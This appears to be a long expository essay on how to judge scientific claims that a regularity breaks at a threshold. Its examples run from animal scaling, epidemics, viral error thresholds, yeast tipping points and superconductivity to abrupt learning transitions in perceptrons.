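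Large animals' bone is no stronger than small animals'. Their bones are somewhat thicker for their length, but that alone would still leave a 12-fold increase in stress. Posture offsets most of this increase. Small mammals move in a crouch and larger ones on straighter legs, which improves the leverage of their muscles about ninefold over the same range of weights. *Secondary ossification center induces and protects growth plate structure* reports a similar partial offset in the cartilage where young bones lengthen. A thousandfold gain in weight raises the pressure there 4.3 to 6.6 times, instead of ten.

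Larger animals can keep straightening their legs only up to about 300 kilograms, when the legs are almost as straight as they can be. Beyond that, animals mostly reduce the stress by moving more slowly. Among mammals other than cats, the fastest runners weigh about 120 kilograms. But some dinosaurs weighed more than 50,000 kilograms, and 81% of the dinosaur species in Dick and Clemente's data were heavier than 120 kilograms. Either conditions then suited large, slow animals, or dinosaurs had a way of reducing stress that no living animal has. A biologist who knew the scaling law and had seen only living mammals could easily have set the maximum size of a land animal far too low.

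The way insects breathe limits their size. They take in air through fine tubes that are closed at one end, and oxygen has to diffuse along the narrowest of them, which is slow over more than about a quarter of an inch. Haldane gave this as the reason hardly any insects are much more than half an inch thick. He thought insects might have grown as large as lobsters if they had evolved a way to pump the air.

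The same kind of reasoning can show that a property will not change with size. The energy needed to jump to a given height is proportional to an animal's weight, and so is the energy its muscles can supply, if muscle makes up the same share of the body in large and small animals. Jump height should therefore depend little on size. A flea jumps about two feet and a man about five, although many people assume that a flea as large as a man could jump a thousand feet.

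### Epidemics

The threshold for an epidemic comes from the same arithmetic as the threshold for a nuclear chain reaction. The *basic reproduction number*, R₀, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune, and it corresponds to k in a reactor. Every chain of infection dies out if R₀ is below 1, but if it is above 1, cases can multiply until too few susceptible people are left.

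Kermack and McKendrick (1927), in *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics*, derived the threshold as a population density. In the simplest version of their model, each infected person infects others at rate κx, where x is the density of susceptible people and κ measures how infectious the disease is. Each infected person recovers or dies at rate l. Cases increase only while κx exceeds l, so an epidemic needs a density above l/κ. R₀ is the actual density divided by this threshold density.

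The model also gives p, the share of the population that eventually catches the disease:

−ln(1 − p) = R₀p

The last column of the table below shows the share of people who would need to be immune beforehand to prevent the epidemic. If a share v of people, chosen at random, is immune, each case infects (1 − v)R₀ others. That number falls to 1 when v equals 1 − 1/R₀, which epidemiologists call the *herd immunity threshold*.

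| R₀ | Share eventually infected | Immune share that prevents an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 18% | 9% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 33% |
| 2.5 | 89% | 60% |
| 4 | 98% | 75% |

The share of people infected stays at zero up to the threshold and then climbs steeply from zero, so the curve has a kink rather than a jump. Epidemics also overshoot the level of immunity that would have prevented them, because many people are still infectious when immunity reaches that level. At an R₀ of 1.1, immunity in 9% of people would prevent an epidemic, but an epidemic that does occur infects 18%. Kermack and McKendrick found that small epidemics leave the density of susceptible people about as far below the threshold as it was above it at the start. *Key questions for modelling COVID-19 exit strategies* likewise warns that an epidemic is not over when a population reaches herd immunity.

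Kermack and McKendrick compared their model with weekly plague deaths in Bombay in 1905 and 1906, and its curve roughly matched the records. This was a weak test because they had chosen the curve's three constants to fit the data, and they admitted that plague, which spreads through rats and fleas, did not strictly satisfy any of the model's assumptions. The threshold is still secure, because a disease cannot keep spreading if each case leads, on average, to fewer than one new case.

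The location of the herd immunity threshold is much less certain than its existence, as the Covid-19 pandemic showed. With an R₀ of 2.5, the standard formula, 1 − 1/R₀, gives a threshold of 60%. *A mathematical model reveals the influence of population heterogeneity on herd immunity* (Britton, Ball and Trapman, 2020) divided a model population into six age groups, then gave a quarter of each group half the normal number of contacts and another quarter twice the normal number. The threshold fell to 43% if people became immune through infection. The epidemic reached the most active people first, and their immunity blocked more transmission than the same number of immune people chosen at random. In the model, 72% of the most active people aged 20 to 39 caught the disease, compared with 15% of the least active people over 60. Random vaccination would still have had to cover 60% of the population.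 Britton and colleagues chose the contact levels arbitrarily and called the 43% figure an illustration.

People also change how much they go out. *Time-dependent heterogeneity leads to transient suppression of the COVID-19 epidemic* (Tkachenko, Maslov and colleagues, 2020) summarised uneven exposure in a number, λ, which changes the herd immunity threshold to 1 − R₀^(−1/λ). If everyone is equally exposed, λ is 1 and the formula reduces to the usual one. The paper estimated a λ of 4 or 5 from data on the first wave in American cities and states. At an R₀ of 2.5, spread would stop once 17% to 20% of people had been infected.

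But much of that unevenness was temporary. Someone who met many people in March might meet few in September, and vice versa, so immunity gradually stopped being concentrated among the most active people. Tkachenko and colleagues estimated the lasting value of λ at about 2, which gives a threshold of 37%. They expected virtually no second wave in New York City in the immediate future, but warned that later waves could follow. The city had a quiet summer and a large second wave that winter, though colder weather and new variants may have contributed.

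This work changed the figure of 60%, which officials and the public had most wanted to know, but it did not cast doubt on the threshold at a reproduction number of 1. *Basic concepts for the Kermack and McKendrick model with static heterogeneity* (2023) extends the theory to populations whose members differ in permanent ways.

### Eigen's error threshold

In 1971 the German chemist Manfred Eigen argued that copying errors limit the length of a genome. Suppose one genetic sequence, the *master*, copies itself σ times as fast as the average of its rivals, and each site has a probability u of being copied wrongly. A sequence of L sites is then copied perfectly with probability (1 − u)ᴸ, which is close to e^(−uL) when u is small.

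For every copy that an average rival makes, the master therefore makes σe^(−uL) perfect copies of itself. It can hold its place in the population only if this number is greater than 1, which gives a maximum length:

L < ln(σ)/u

Beyond this length, the master no longer outcompetes its own faulty copies, and the population spreads across a vast number of sequences. The table shows the master's eventual share of the population if it copies itself ten times as fast as its rivals and one site in 10,000 is miscopied. The formula for the share, (σe^(−uL) − 1)/(σ − 1), ignores the rare errors that turn a faulty copy back into the master.

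| Genome length (sites) | Master's share of the population |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 56% |
| 10,000 | 30% |
| 20,000 | 4% |
| 23,000 | 0.03% |
| 23,026 and above | 0 |

The maximum length depends far more on the error rate than on the master's advantage. Raising σ from 10 to 100 only doubles the maximum length, while cutting the error rate to a tenth raises it tenfold. RNA viruses broadly fit this pattern. They copy their genomes inaccurately, and most have short genomes. Coronaviruses, whose genomes of about 30,000 sites are among the longest of any RNA virus, have an enzyme that corrects copying errors.

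The derivation makes the strong assumption that one sequence copies faster than all the others, which copy at about the same rate. If each additional mutation instead slows copying by the same proportion, a higher error rate shifts the population smoothly towards sequences with more mutations, and there is no threshold. Whether a threshold exists therefore depends on how mutations affect fitness, just as whether a critical temperature exists depends on whether the spins form a line or a grid.

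Shane Crotty, Craig Cameron and Raul Andino tested the idea on poliovirus in *RNA virus error catastrophe* (2001). They used ribavirin, an antiviral drug that causes mutations when the virus's copying enzyme inserts it in place of a normal building block of RNA. A dose that increased mutations 9.7-fold reduced the infectivity of the viral genomes by 99.3% after a single round of infection. The researchers called this a direct demonstration of error catastrophe, the collapse that follows when a population crosses Eigen's threshold, and concluded that poliovirus normally exists at the edge of viability.

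Two results suggest that ribavirin harmed the virus largely by causing mutations, although the drug also reduces the infected cell's supply of GTP, another building block of RNA. Crotty and his colleagues measured how infectious each genome was, whereas a shortage of GTP would mainly reduce the number of genomes. In 2003, Julie Pfeiffer and Karla Kirkegaard also reported that a poliovirus resistant to ribavirin had a more accurate copying enzyme.

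It is harder to show that the mutations pushed the virus across Eigen's threshold. Infectivity would fall by 99.3% if each genome gained an average of five lethal mutations, since e⁻⁵ is about 0.7%. That decline is smooth, and no threshold is needed to explain it.

*Theory of Lethal Mutagenesis for Viruses* (2007), by James Bull, Rafael Sanjuán and Claus Wilke, raised a more basic problem, which is that a population can cross Eigen's threshold and go on growing. The threshold determines which sequences predominate, whereas extinction depends on absolute numbers. If each infection would cause R new ones in the absence of mutations, and each new genome gains an average of U harmful mutations, the population dies out roughly when Re^(−U) falls below 1. Eigen's condition looks very similar, but in place of R, which measures the virus's own output, it has σ, which measures an advantage over rivals.

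A population can meet one condition without the other. If every mutation is lethal, no mutants survive to displace the master sequence, however high the error rate is, but the population still dies out once Re^(−U) is below 1. The ribavirin experiments are therefore good evidence that extra mutations can destroy a virus population, but they provide little evidence on whether real viruses have the threshold Eigen derived.

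### The collapse of yeast populations

A population can also collapse because its members depend on each other. Budding yeast breaks down sucrose outside the cell, so each cell feeds partly on sugar that its neighbours have released. Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (*Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, 2012) used this dependence to build a population with a measurable threshold. Their yeast grew about 40% faster at intermediate densities than at low ones.

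Every day they moved a small part of each culture into fresh sucrose solution. At a *dilution factor* of 750, for example, they transferred one cell in 750 and discarded the rest, which has the same effect as a high death rate. The dilution factor was the control variable, and they repeated the experiment at eight values.

At a dilution factor of 250, the cultures always settled at a stable density. Between 500 and 1,600, cultures survived only if they started above a critical density. Those that started below it were too sparse to feed each other and went extinct. As the dilution factor rose, the stable density fell and the critical density rose until the two met at about 1,600, above which every population collapsed.

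This *tipping point* resembles the point in mean-field theory at which a reversed field flips a magnet. Recovery from small disturbances slows beforehand, as it does in nickel near its critical temperature. Physicists and ecologists call this *critical slowing down*. A population can reach the tipping point while it is still large, so its size alone gives little warning.

To look for the slowing, Dai and colleagues followed at least 46 replicate populations at each dilution factor for five days. They measured the *autocorrelation time*, which is roughly how long a random deviation from the average density lasts. It rose from less than two days in healthy populations to more than a week in those near the tipping point, as the dilution factor went beyond 1,200. The fluctuations also grew, and their size relative to the average density increased more than fourfold. A third proposed warning sign,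 growing lopsidedness in the fluctuations, did not appear.

The experiment also showed that a strong shock could destroy a population that was only about halfway to the tipping point and had no clear warning signs. Dai and colleagues exposed some populations to a day of salty water, at dilution factors of up to 825. Those at low dilution factors recovered, but those at the higher ones went extinct, even though the fluctuations did not begin to grow substantially until a dilution factor of about 1,000.

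Estimating the distance to a tipping point of this kind is also difficult. In the standard theory, the recovery rate falls as the square root of the remaining distance, so halfway to the threshold it is 71% of its starting value. An observer who drew a straight line through those two points would place the collapse 71% further from the starting point than it really is. Plotting the square of the recovery rate would correct the error, but an observer would have reason to do that only if they already knew the type of threshold.

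Dai and colleagues found the tipping point by crossing it, and they held each population at a constant dilution factor during measurement. Their results confirm that slowing occurs before a collapse of this type. They did not use the slowing to predict an unknown threshold. A fishery manager would have to do so from a single record of one fish stock.

### False alarms and missed collapses

In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings examined how reliable such warnings would be outside the laboratory. They found that common indicators could have severe error rates even under favourable assumptions, and that an indicator based on a model of the particular system did better.

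Part of the apparent success of early-warning signals came from how researchers chose their examples. Some populations collapse by chance after a run of bad years, even though underlying conditions have not changed and no tipping point is near. The bad years produce a large, slow swing in the record just before the collapse, which looks like critical slowing down. As Boettiger (2012) explains, researchers who search historical records for sudden transitions may be selecting such cases, and would then mistake these swings for signs of an approaching tipping point.

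Boettiger and Hastings used the term "prosecutor's fallacy" for the mistake of judging early warning signals only by systems that later collapsed. In court, the fallacy is to confuse the chance of seeing the evidence if the defendant is innocent with the chance that the defendant is innocent given the evidence. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 lakes are approaching a tipping point. A test that detects 80% of these and gives a false alarm for 10% of the others will raise 8 correct alarms and 99 false ones. A study of only the 10 lakes that later collapsed would report a success rate of 80%, but only about 7% of all the alarms would be correct.

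*Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) describes how researchers can usually find a combination of measurement, filter and alarm level that would have predicted past events, but that may give false alarms or miss the next event. The paper also models one system that drives another. In some cases, the first system gives warning before it tips but the second does not.

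Even near a tipping point, a measured variable may not show slowing, because only some combinations of the many interacting variables in a lake or forest slow down. According to *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), an indicator works only if the measured quantity is strongly tied to the slowest of these combinations, and other processes can look like slowing when no tipping point is near. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) uses three simple models to show that when several variables interact, the usual signs may appear only very close to the threshold.

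Field evidence for early warning signals is mixed. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a recent review, finds the strongest support in shallow lakes that are filling with nutrients and algae, and weak, inconsistent signals in coral reefs. It attributes the difference to the lakes mostly losing stability gradually, as the yeast did, while reefs mostly collapse in other ways. A later study, *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026), found that slowing in hive temperature gave no useful warning of colony collapse.

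The presence or absence of slowing is therefore poor evidence of whether an ecosystem is in danger, unless researchers have independent reasons to think that this type of tipping point lies ahead. Dai and colleagues had such reasons because they knew how their yeast fed and had designed the experiment around it.

### Varied parts and changing parameters

McKenzie points out that solids and liquids are simple enough for definitive analysis, while brains and economies are not. The atoms in a piece of nickel are also practically identical, so their average behaviour is a good guide to the whole. People differ, so two cities with the same R₀ and the same number of immune residents can be on opposite sides of the herd immunity threshold, depending on which residents are immune.

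Biological parameters can also change because a threshold is near. Ribavirin favors viruses that copy themselves more accurately, people stay at home when an epidemic grows, and heavier mammals evolved straighter legs. Each response moves the threshold or changes the system's distance from it. By contrast, heating nickel towards its critical temperature does not strengthen the coupling between its atoms. A parameter measured far from a biological threshold may have a different value closer to it.

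Biologists can compensate for some of this by testing the mechanism directly. Jeff Gore, who led the yeast research, told MIT News that a tipping point is a reasonable explanation for sudden changes in the wild but very hard to prove there. In a laboratory, biologists can replace the sucrose with a sugar that cells do not have to break down together and see whether the critical density disappears. Nobody can run this kind of experiment on the rise of human intelligence, because it happened once and left no replicate populations.

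## What made these threshold claims principled

Kamerlingh Onnes put helium's critical temperature at 5.3 K a year before he liquefied the gas. T. D. Lee argued that Fermi's theory had to fail below about 620 GeV when no experiment had yet seen it fail. But Kamerlingh Onnes had estimated less than 2 K only a year earlier, and Lee's article also contained a prediction that went nowhere. The good predictions and the bad ones came from the same people, so what separates them is the grounds for each. Six tests bring this out:

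1. Is there a measurable control variable?
2. Do the people making the claim state which quantity or law changes?
3. Is there a mechanism, with evidence for it from the near side, where the regularity still holds?
4. Do they state a location or a bound in advance?
5. Do they say what carries over to the far side and what does not?
6. Is there a result that would count against the claim?

### The tests applied

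A control variable has to put systems in order, so that people can agree which system is closer to the threshold. The number of layers did this for the Chicago pile. Ammonia and phosphorus trifluoride both have four atoms but flip at very different rates, so the number of atoms does not order Anderson's molecules in this way.

An experimenter who wants to test the claim that nickel loses its magnetisation at 627 K knows what to measure. The claim that ribavirin pushes poliovirus into "error catastrophe" was less clear, because the term could mean either the loss of the master sequence or the extinction of the population.

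A mechanism explains why a regularity holds before the threshold and implies that it will stop holding beyond it. Helium condenses because its atoms attract each other, and Kamerlingh Onnes could measure that attraction in the gas. Lord Kelvin also had a mechanism, but little evidence for it. At the start of the twentieth century he proposed that electrons freeze onto the atoms of a very cold metal, so that as the metal cools its electrical resistance falls to a minimum and then climbs towards infinity at absolute zero. According to a history of the Leiden experiments in Physics Today (2010), Kamerlingh Onnes at first seems to have believed this, and reported a trace of a minimum in measurements that went down to 14 K. In December 1910 he cooled platinum much further and found that its resistance stayed constant below 4.25 K, which ruled out Kelvin's theory.

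In Lee's article, the argument about Fermi's theory passes the location test because it gave an upper limit. His argument from the infinities in quantum electrodynamics fails because it gave no such limit, so a physicist could not tell whether a failed search had gone far enough.

Haldane's account of body size clearly states what changes with scale and what doesn't. The load on each square inch of bone rises with an animal's height, but the height it can jump hardly changes. By contrast, the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb assumed without any reason that lithium-7, which is almost inert with slow neutrons, would also be almost inert with very fast ones.

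A search at high enough energy could have refuted the 1977 argument about the Higgs boson by finding neither of the things it allowed. The naturalness argument for new particles near 1 TeV could also have been refuted at first, but it became much harder to refute as physicists raised the expected energy after failed searches.

Evidence against a threshold claim can be found before the threshold is crossed, which matters when crossing is dangerous. If Bothe's measurement of graphite had been correct, it would have shown that a pile of uranium and graphite has no critical size, without anyone having to build one.

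The table applies the tests to the main precedents. Its entries are judgements about each claim as it stood before anyone knew the outcome, and some are debatable.

| Claim | 1. Control variable | 2. What changes | 3. Mechanism | 4. Location or bound | 5. What carries over | 6. Possible refutation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helium's critical temperature is about 5 K | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Correct to about 2% |
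| The Chicago pile goes critical near layer 56 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, at low power | Yes | Correct |
| Fermi's theory fails below 620 GeV | Yes | Yes | Yes | Bound | Yes | Yes | W boson at 80 GeV |
| A Higgs or strong interactions near 1 TeV | Yes | Yes | Yes | Bound | Yes | Yes | Higgs at 125 GeV |
| New particles near 1 TeV (naturalness) | Yes | Partly | Partly | At first | Yes | At first | None found so far |
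| An epidemic needs R₀ above 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Secure, but herd immunity level uncertain |
| Yeast collapses if diluted too much | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Found by crossing |
| Ribavirin pushes poliovirus past Eigen's threshold | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Unresolved |

### Which tests are necessary

Adding up the passes would be a mistake, as a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman shows (discussed in Norton's *A Material Theory of Induction*, 2003). Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is green when examined before some future time T, and blue otherwise. Every green emerald examined so far fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green".

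The grue hypothesis is a threshold claim that passes five of the six tests. The control variable is the date, the quantity that changes is colour, and the threshold is at T. Its supporters can add that emeralds will stay as hard as ever, and that a green emerald first examined after T would refute them. But nobody should believe the hypothesis, because its supporters have no reason to expect the colour to change.

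A principled claim must therefore pass the mechanism test. It must also pass the tests for a control variable and a changed quantity, since without them a mechanism has nothing definite to explain. The test for a possible refutation is necessary too, because evidence supports a mechanism only if it could have turned out otherwise. People who can't name any result that would count against their mechanism have probably not tested it against evidence at all.

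A threshold claim can be principled without saying where the threshold is or what carries over past it. Peierls and Griffiths proved that the two-dimensional magnet has a critical temperature without finding its value. Dai and colleagues had good reason to expect their yeast to have a tipping point, but found it only by letting populations collapse. Those omissions do limit how a claim can be used. Someone who has shown only that a threshold exists can't give a figure for it, and anyone who wants to set aside a particular piece of evidence from before the threshold has to explain why that piece, rather than some other, won't carry over.

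The list deliberately omits precursors, because requiring them would rule out the claim that water freezes. Freezing is a first-order transition, and the Complexity Science Hub's *new insights into hard-to-predict transitions* notes that such transitions lack long cascades of microscopic changes. When the proposed mechanism predicts a precursor, checking for it is part of the mechanism test. For example, the neutron count in the Chicago pile had to rise if the theory was right, so a level count would have been evidence against the theory.

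### Continuity needs support as well

It is tempting to treat "the pattern continues" as the default and to ask for reasons only from people who expect a break. Norton's theory of induction explains why this is too easy. He compares two inferences:

- Some samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, so all samples of bismuth do.
- Some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, so all samples of wax do.

Inferring the melting point of all bismuth from a few samples is so safe that chemistry textbooks rely on it, but the same form of inference is poor for wax. Bismuth is an element, and samples of one element generally have similar physical properties. This fact supports the inference about bismuth. No such fact supports the one about wax, because "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. Even elements can be exceptions, since sulfur has several forms with different melting points.

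Norton argues that all induction works like this. A general principle that nature is uniform would not help, because nature is uniform only in some respects, and specifying them means stating particular facts or laws. He concludes that people control the risk of an induction by learning more about its subject.

Anyone who expects a regularity to hold through a large change in the control variable therefore also needs a reason. Haldane had one for jump height, because an animal's weight and the energy of its muscles grow in proportion. The Hanford reactor's designers had a weaker reason for assuming that no fission product would absorb neutrons far more strongly than anything then known.

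The supporting facts are themselves products of induction, so one could object that the problem has only moved. Norton thinks his theory escapes the classic version of this problem, which arises for theories that rely on universal rules. Whether or not he is right, we can still ask what makes the near side and the far side of a threshold alike in the relevant respect. Sometimes nobody has an answer, and then the evidence doesn't justify confidence in either continuity or a break.

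### Superconductivity

Before 1911, physicists disagreed about what happens to electrical resistance near absolute zero. Paul Drude had treated the electrons in a metal as a gas and deduced that resistance falls in proportion to absolute temperature (van Delft and Kes, 2011, *The Discovery of Superconductivity*). Kelvin expected resistance to become infinite. Others thought it would level off, according to the American Physical Society.

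The platinum experiment of December 1910 ruled out Kelvin's view. Kamerlingh Onnes attributed the remaining resistance to impurities, since purer samples had less, and concluded that a sufficiently pure metal would have none at the temperature of liquid helium. He chose mercury for the next experiment because his laboratory could purify it by distillation and its resistance was still falling steeply at 14 K.

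On 8 April 1911 his team cooled mercury to about 3 K and found its resistance "practically zero". He reported that this confirmed his predictions, and on the evidence he then had, it did. But when the team warmed the mercury slowly on 23 May, its resistance rose almost 400-fold within a tenth of a degree just above 4.2 K, far faster than his model could explain. In a more careful experiment in October, the resistance jumped from too small to measure to about 0.1 ohms within a hundredth of a degree.

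Kamerlingh Onnes was also wrong to attribute the vanishing resistance to the mercury's purity. In 1912 his team deliberately contaminated the mercury with other metals, and the resistance vanished just as before. He noted that they might have saved much of the time spent on purification. He had correctly predicted that the resistance would vanish, but he had not predicted a threshold.

On the same day in April the team crossed another threshold without realising it. The helium suddenly stopped boiling as it cooled towards its lowest temperature, and the team recorded this in the notebook as a curiosity. The helium had passed the transition at 2.2 K, below which it flows without friction. Nobody had a theory from which to work out which quantity to watch.

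Physicists had no satisfactory theory of how electrons produce superconductivity until 1957. *Failed theories of superconductivity* (2010) lists Einstein, Bohr, Landau, Heisenberg and Feynman among those who had tried to develop one, and describes any attempt before the quantum mechanics of 1925 and 1926 as hopeless.

Suppose that in 1910 someone had announced that mercury would abruptly lose all its resistance at 4.2 K. The claim would have specified a control variable, a changed quantity and an exact location. It would have been easy to refute if false, and it was in fact true. But the person making it would have had no more reason for it than Goodman's emerald theorist has for choosing T. The same guess about platinum would have been wrong at every temperature the laboratory reached, and no fact known in 1910 distinguished the two metals in this respect. Physicists who expected mercury's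 resistance to fall smoothly were assuming that all metals behave alike, but metals differ from one another here, more like samples of wax than samples of bismuth.

A real threshold can therefore exist even when nobody has good grounds to predict it. Failing the mechanism test is a reason to withhold confidence in a claim, but it does not show that the claim is false or justify confidence that the pattern will continue.

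A claim can also become better grounded before any theory explains it, because well-tested facts about similar materials can partly substitute for a mechanism. By the end of 1912, the Leiden team had found that tin and lead were superconductors. From then on, a physicist could reasonably expect some other metals to be superconductors too, more than 40 years before anyone could say why. Even a known mechanism does not always show where a threshold lies. The critical temperature of magnesium diboride, about 40 K, surprised physicists decades after the theory arrived in 1957, although van Delft and Kes report that the theory explained it within a year of its discovery.

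### Limits and rescues

Every threshold claim narrows an earlier claim. Once physicists restrict Fermi's theory to energies below 620 GeV, it no longer rules out any result above that. An inventor who says his free-energy machine works only at sizes nobody has built also narrows his claim, so a critic needs a way to distinguish the two cases.

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos offered a standard for judging changes to a theory in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968). He uses *content* to mean the set of observable events that a theory forbids. Building on Karl Popper, he calls a theory better than its rival if it forbids more and some of this extra content proves correct. A "content-decreasing" change removes a conflict with the evidence by making the theory forbid less. His example is a defender of Newton who says that "all bodies are Newtonian except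 for seventeen anomalous ones".

By this standard, the limit on Fermi's theory was justified. Physicists gave up its predictions at high energies but gained a new prediction, that something else had to appear below a stated energy, and the discovery of the W boson confirmed it. The inventor gives up every testable prediction without making a new one.

Lakatos allowed a defence time to succeed. One of his examples is Prout's theory that the atomic weight of every pure element is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chemists had measured 35.5 for chlorine, even after purifying it by every method they had. Instead of making an exception for chlorine, a defender could reply that the purified gas was still a mixture. That would have been a new claim, which others could test once they had better ways to separate the gas. Natural chlorine is a mixture of two isotopes, with atomic weights close to 35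 and 37.

For this reason Lakatos judged a series of theories over time, not any single version. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains, he called a series *degenerating* if its successive versions stop making new predictions or if those predictions keep failing, but he thought such a series could recover. Naturalness succeeded with the charm quark, but its record at the LHC looks like degeneration. Lakatos also accepted unexplained exceptions as long as scientists treated them as real problems. Koberinski's *The breakdown of effective field theory in particle physics* (2024) treats the Higgs mass and the energy of empty space this way, as reasons to look beyond the framework of effective theories.

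Lakatos's standard is hard to apply to a threshold that nobody has crossed, because a claim's extra predictions about what lies beyond it are still untested. Until someone crosses it, the claim can gain support only if its mechanism also makes new predictions about what happens below the threshold. Fermi's mechanism made such predictions, and each morning's neutron measurement in the unfinished pile could have contradicted them.

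### When a precedent supports a new claim

Thresholds in physics and biology show that regularities sometimes fail, but they don't by themselves make a threshold more likely in another system. That requires an analogy between the systems, and philosophers have worked out a good deal about when such an analogy supports a conclusion.

Counting similarities does not work as a way to judge an analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", said of lines. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to conclude that congruent lines do, because the shared properties have nothing to do with why swans gather.

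In 1966 Mary Hesse proposed that the known similarities must be causally related to the feature that the argument transfers, and that the two systems must not differ in any essential respect. Her requirements are on the right track but too strict. Benjamin Franklin expected lightning to be attracted by pointed metal, as electricity was in his laboratory, because the two were alike in twelve other ways. He knew of no causal link between those twelve and the thirteenth, but the argument was still reasonable. Paul Bartha's more flexible version has two conditions:

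- *Prior association*: in the familiar system, there is a clear connection between the shared features and the feature in question.
- *Potential for generalisation*: there is reason to think that the same connection could hold in the new system, and no known difference breaks it.

Galileo's comparison of the Moon with the Earth shows how an analogy can support one conclusion and fail to support another. As Norton's later book, *The Material Theory of Induction*, reconstructs the argument, Galileo saw bright spots appear in the dark part of the Moon, ahead of the advancing sunlight, and grow until they joined it. Mountain tops on Earth catch the morning sun like this because light travels in straight lines, which is equally true on the Moon. He inferred that the Moon has mountains up to four miles high, a figure that compares well with modern ones. The analogy does not support the conclusion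 that the Moon has seas, even though its depressions looked like them. Basins on Earth hold seas because there is water to fill them, and the Moon's basins are dry.

An analogy can itself have a threshold. Engineers use the *Reynolds analogy* to estimate how quickly gas flowing through a pipe loses heat to the walls. They base the estimate on how much friction slows the gas, which is easier to measure. The analogy assumes that the same process carries both heat and momentum to the wall. The estimate is rough but usable for turbulent gases, and it fails when the flow is smooth. Engineers learned this by measuring, and could not have learned it from a general rule about analogies.

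Norton concludes that there is no universal rule for good analogies, and that each depends on a fact about the systems being compared. Bartha (2020) agrees that no universal formal scheme exists. The encyclopedia includes the objection that Norton's view gives people no useful criteria for most analogies, including those where the common fact is what they are trying to establish. Bartha's conditions are still useful as questions to ask, even if they can't settle every case.

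The comparison between a nuclear chain reaction and an epidemic holds up well on these questions. The critical value in a reactor is 1 because neutrons multiply, and infections multiply in the same way, so the threshold transfers. The speed of growth does not transfer, because it depends on delayed neutrons in a reactor and on the course of the illness in an epidemic. The stability of the multiplication factor does not transfer either, because people change their behaviour during an epidemic.

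A good analogy may make a hypothesis more probable, or it may show only that the hypothesis deserves investigation. Franklin treated his analogy only as a reason to investigate, and followed his list of similarities with "Let the experiment be made."

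## Abrupt changes in neural networks

Neural networks are a good place to look for thresholds that pass the six tests, because researchers can train the same network hundreds of times and change one condition at a time. A neural network turns inputs into outputs by multiplying and adding numbers, and *training* adjusts some of these numbers, the *weights*, until the outputs match a set of examples. Physicists have calculated where performance jumps in the simplest networks, but researchers still disagree about whether the jumps reported in large language models are real.

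### The perceptron

The *perceptron* multiplies each of N inputs by a weight, adds the results, and outputs +1 if the total is positive and −1 if negative. Suppose the inputs and weights are also all +1 or −1. A "teacher" perceptron with unknown weights labels some random inputs, and a "student" perceptron has to find weights that give the same labels. The control variable is α, the number of examples per weight, so 1,500 examples for 1,000 weights give an α of 1.5.

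The student's accuracy on new inputs depends on its overlap with the teacher, R, which is the fraction of weights that match minus the fraction that differ. (Magnetisation is defined the same way, with spins in place of weights.) The student gets a new input wrong with probability arccos(R)/π. This is 50% when R is 0, about 25% when R is 0.7 and zero when R is 1.

Counting the students that fit the examples helps explain why perfect learning can arrive suddenly. About e^(0.423N) possible students have an overlap of 0.7 with the teacher. Each example rules out about 25.3% of those that remain, so after αN examples the average number left is about e^((0.423 − 0.292α)N). When N is large, this number is huge if α is well below 1.448 and practically zero if α is well above it. Students with any other overlap below 1 are eliminated sooner, so beyond 1.448 only the teacher's weights fit the examples.

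The actual threshold is somewhat lower, because a few unusual sets of examples leave huge numbers of wrong students and raise the average. Around 1990, Géza Györgyi and other physicists calculated that for a typical set the jump comes at about 1.25 examples per weight, but their method was not rigorous. In *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* (1991), Baum and Lyuu proved that 2.08 examples per weight are enough. Lyuu and Rivin lowered this to 1.448 in *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*. In *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017), Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues proved the physicists' formula, which puts the jump at about 1.249.

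Kinzel (1997), in *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks*, describes a version with noisy training, in which the student sometimes settles on weights that get examples wrong. As in a magnet, it ends up where a free energy is lowest:

F = α·ε(R) − T·S(R)

Here ε is the error rate, T is the amount of noise and S is the logarithm of the number of students with overlap R, divided by N. When the noise is high, only the ratio α/T matters. The free energy always has a minimum at R = 1, where the student matches the teacher. When α/T is small, it also has a minimum at a lower overlap, because there are so many mediocre students. The error rates below follow from this formula.

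| α/T | Error rate at the mediocre minimum | Lower minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45% | Mediocre |
| 1.0 | 39% | Mediocre |
| 1.5 | 33% | Mediocre |
| 1.69 | 30% | Equal |
| 2.0 | 24% | Perfect |
| Above 2.08 | No such minimum | Perfect |

A student network that always reaches the lowest free energy drops from a 30% error rate to zero when the number of training examples per weight, divided by the training temperature, reaches 1.69. A straight line through its error rates at 1.0 and 1.5 would not reach zero until about 4.2. A student can also stay stuck until 2.08 at the free-energy minimum where it still makes errors, much as clean water can stay liquid below 0 °C.

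Some of these jumps come without warning. Barbier and colleagues studied a perceptron that outputs +1 when its total is far from zero in either direction and −1 when it is close to zero. When the boundary is set so that both outputs are equally common, even the best possible student does no better than guessing until α, the number of examples per weight, reaches 1. Above that, it can be perfect. Fewer examples could not suffice, because each label carries at most one bit of information and the N weights contain N bits.

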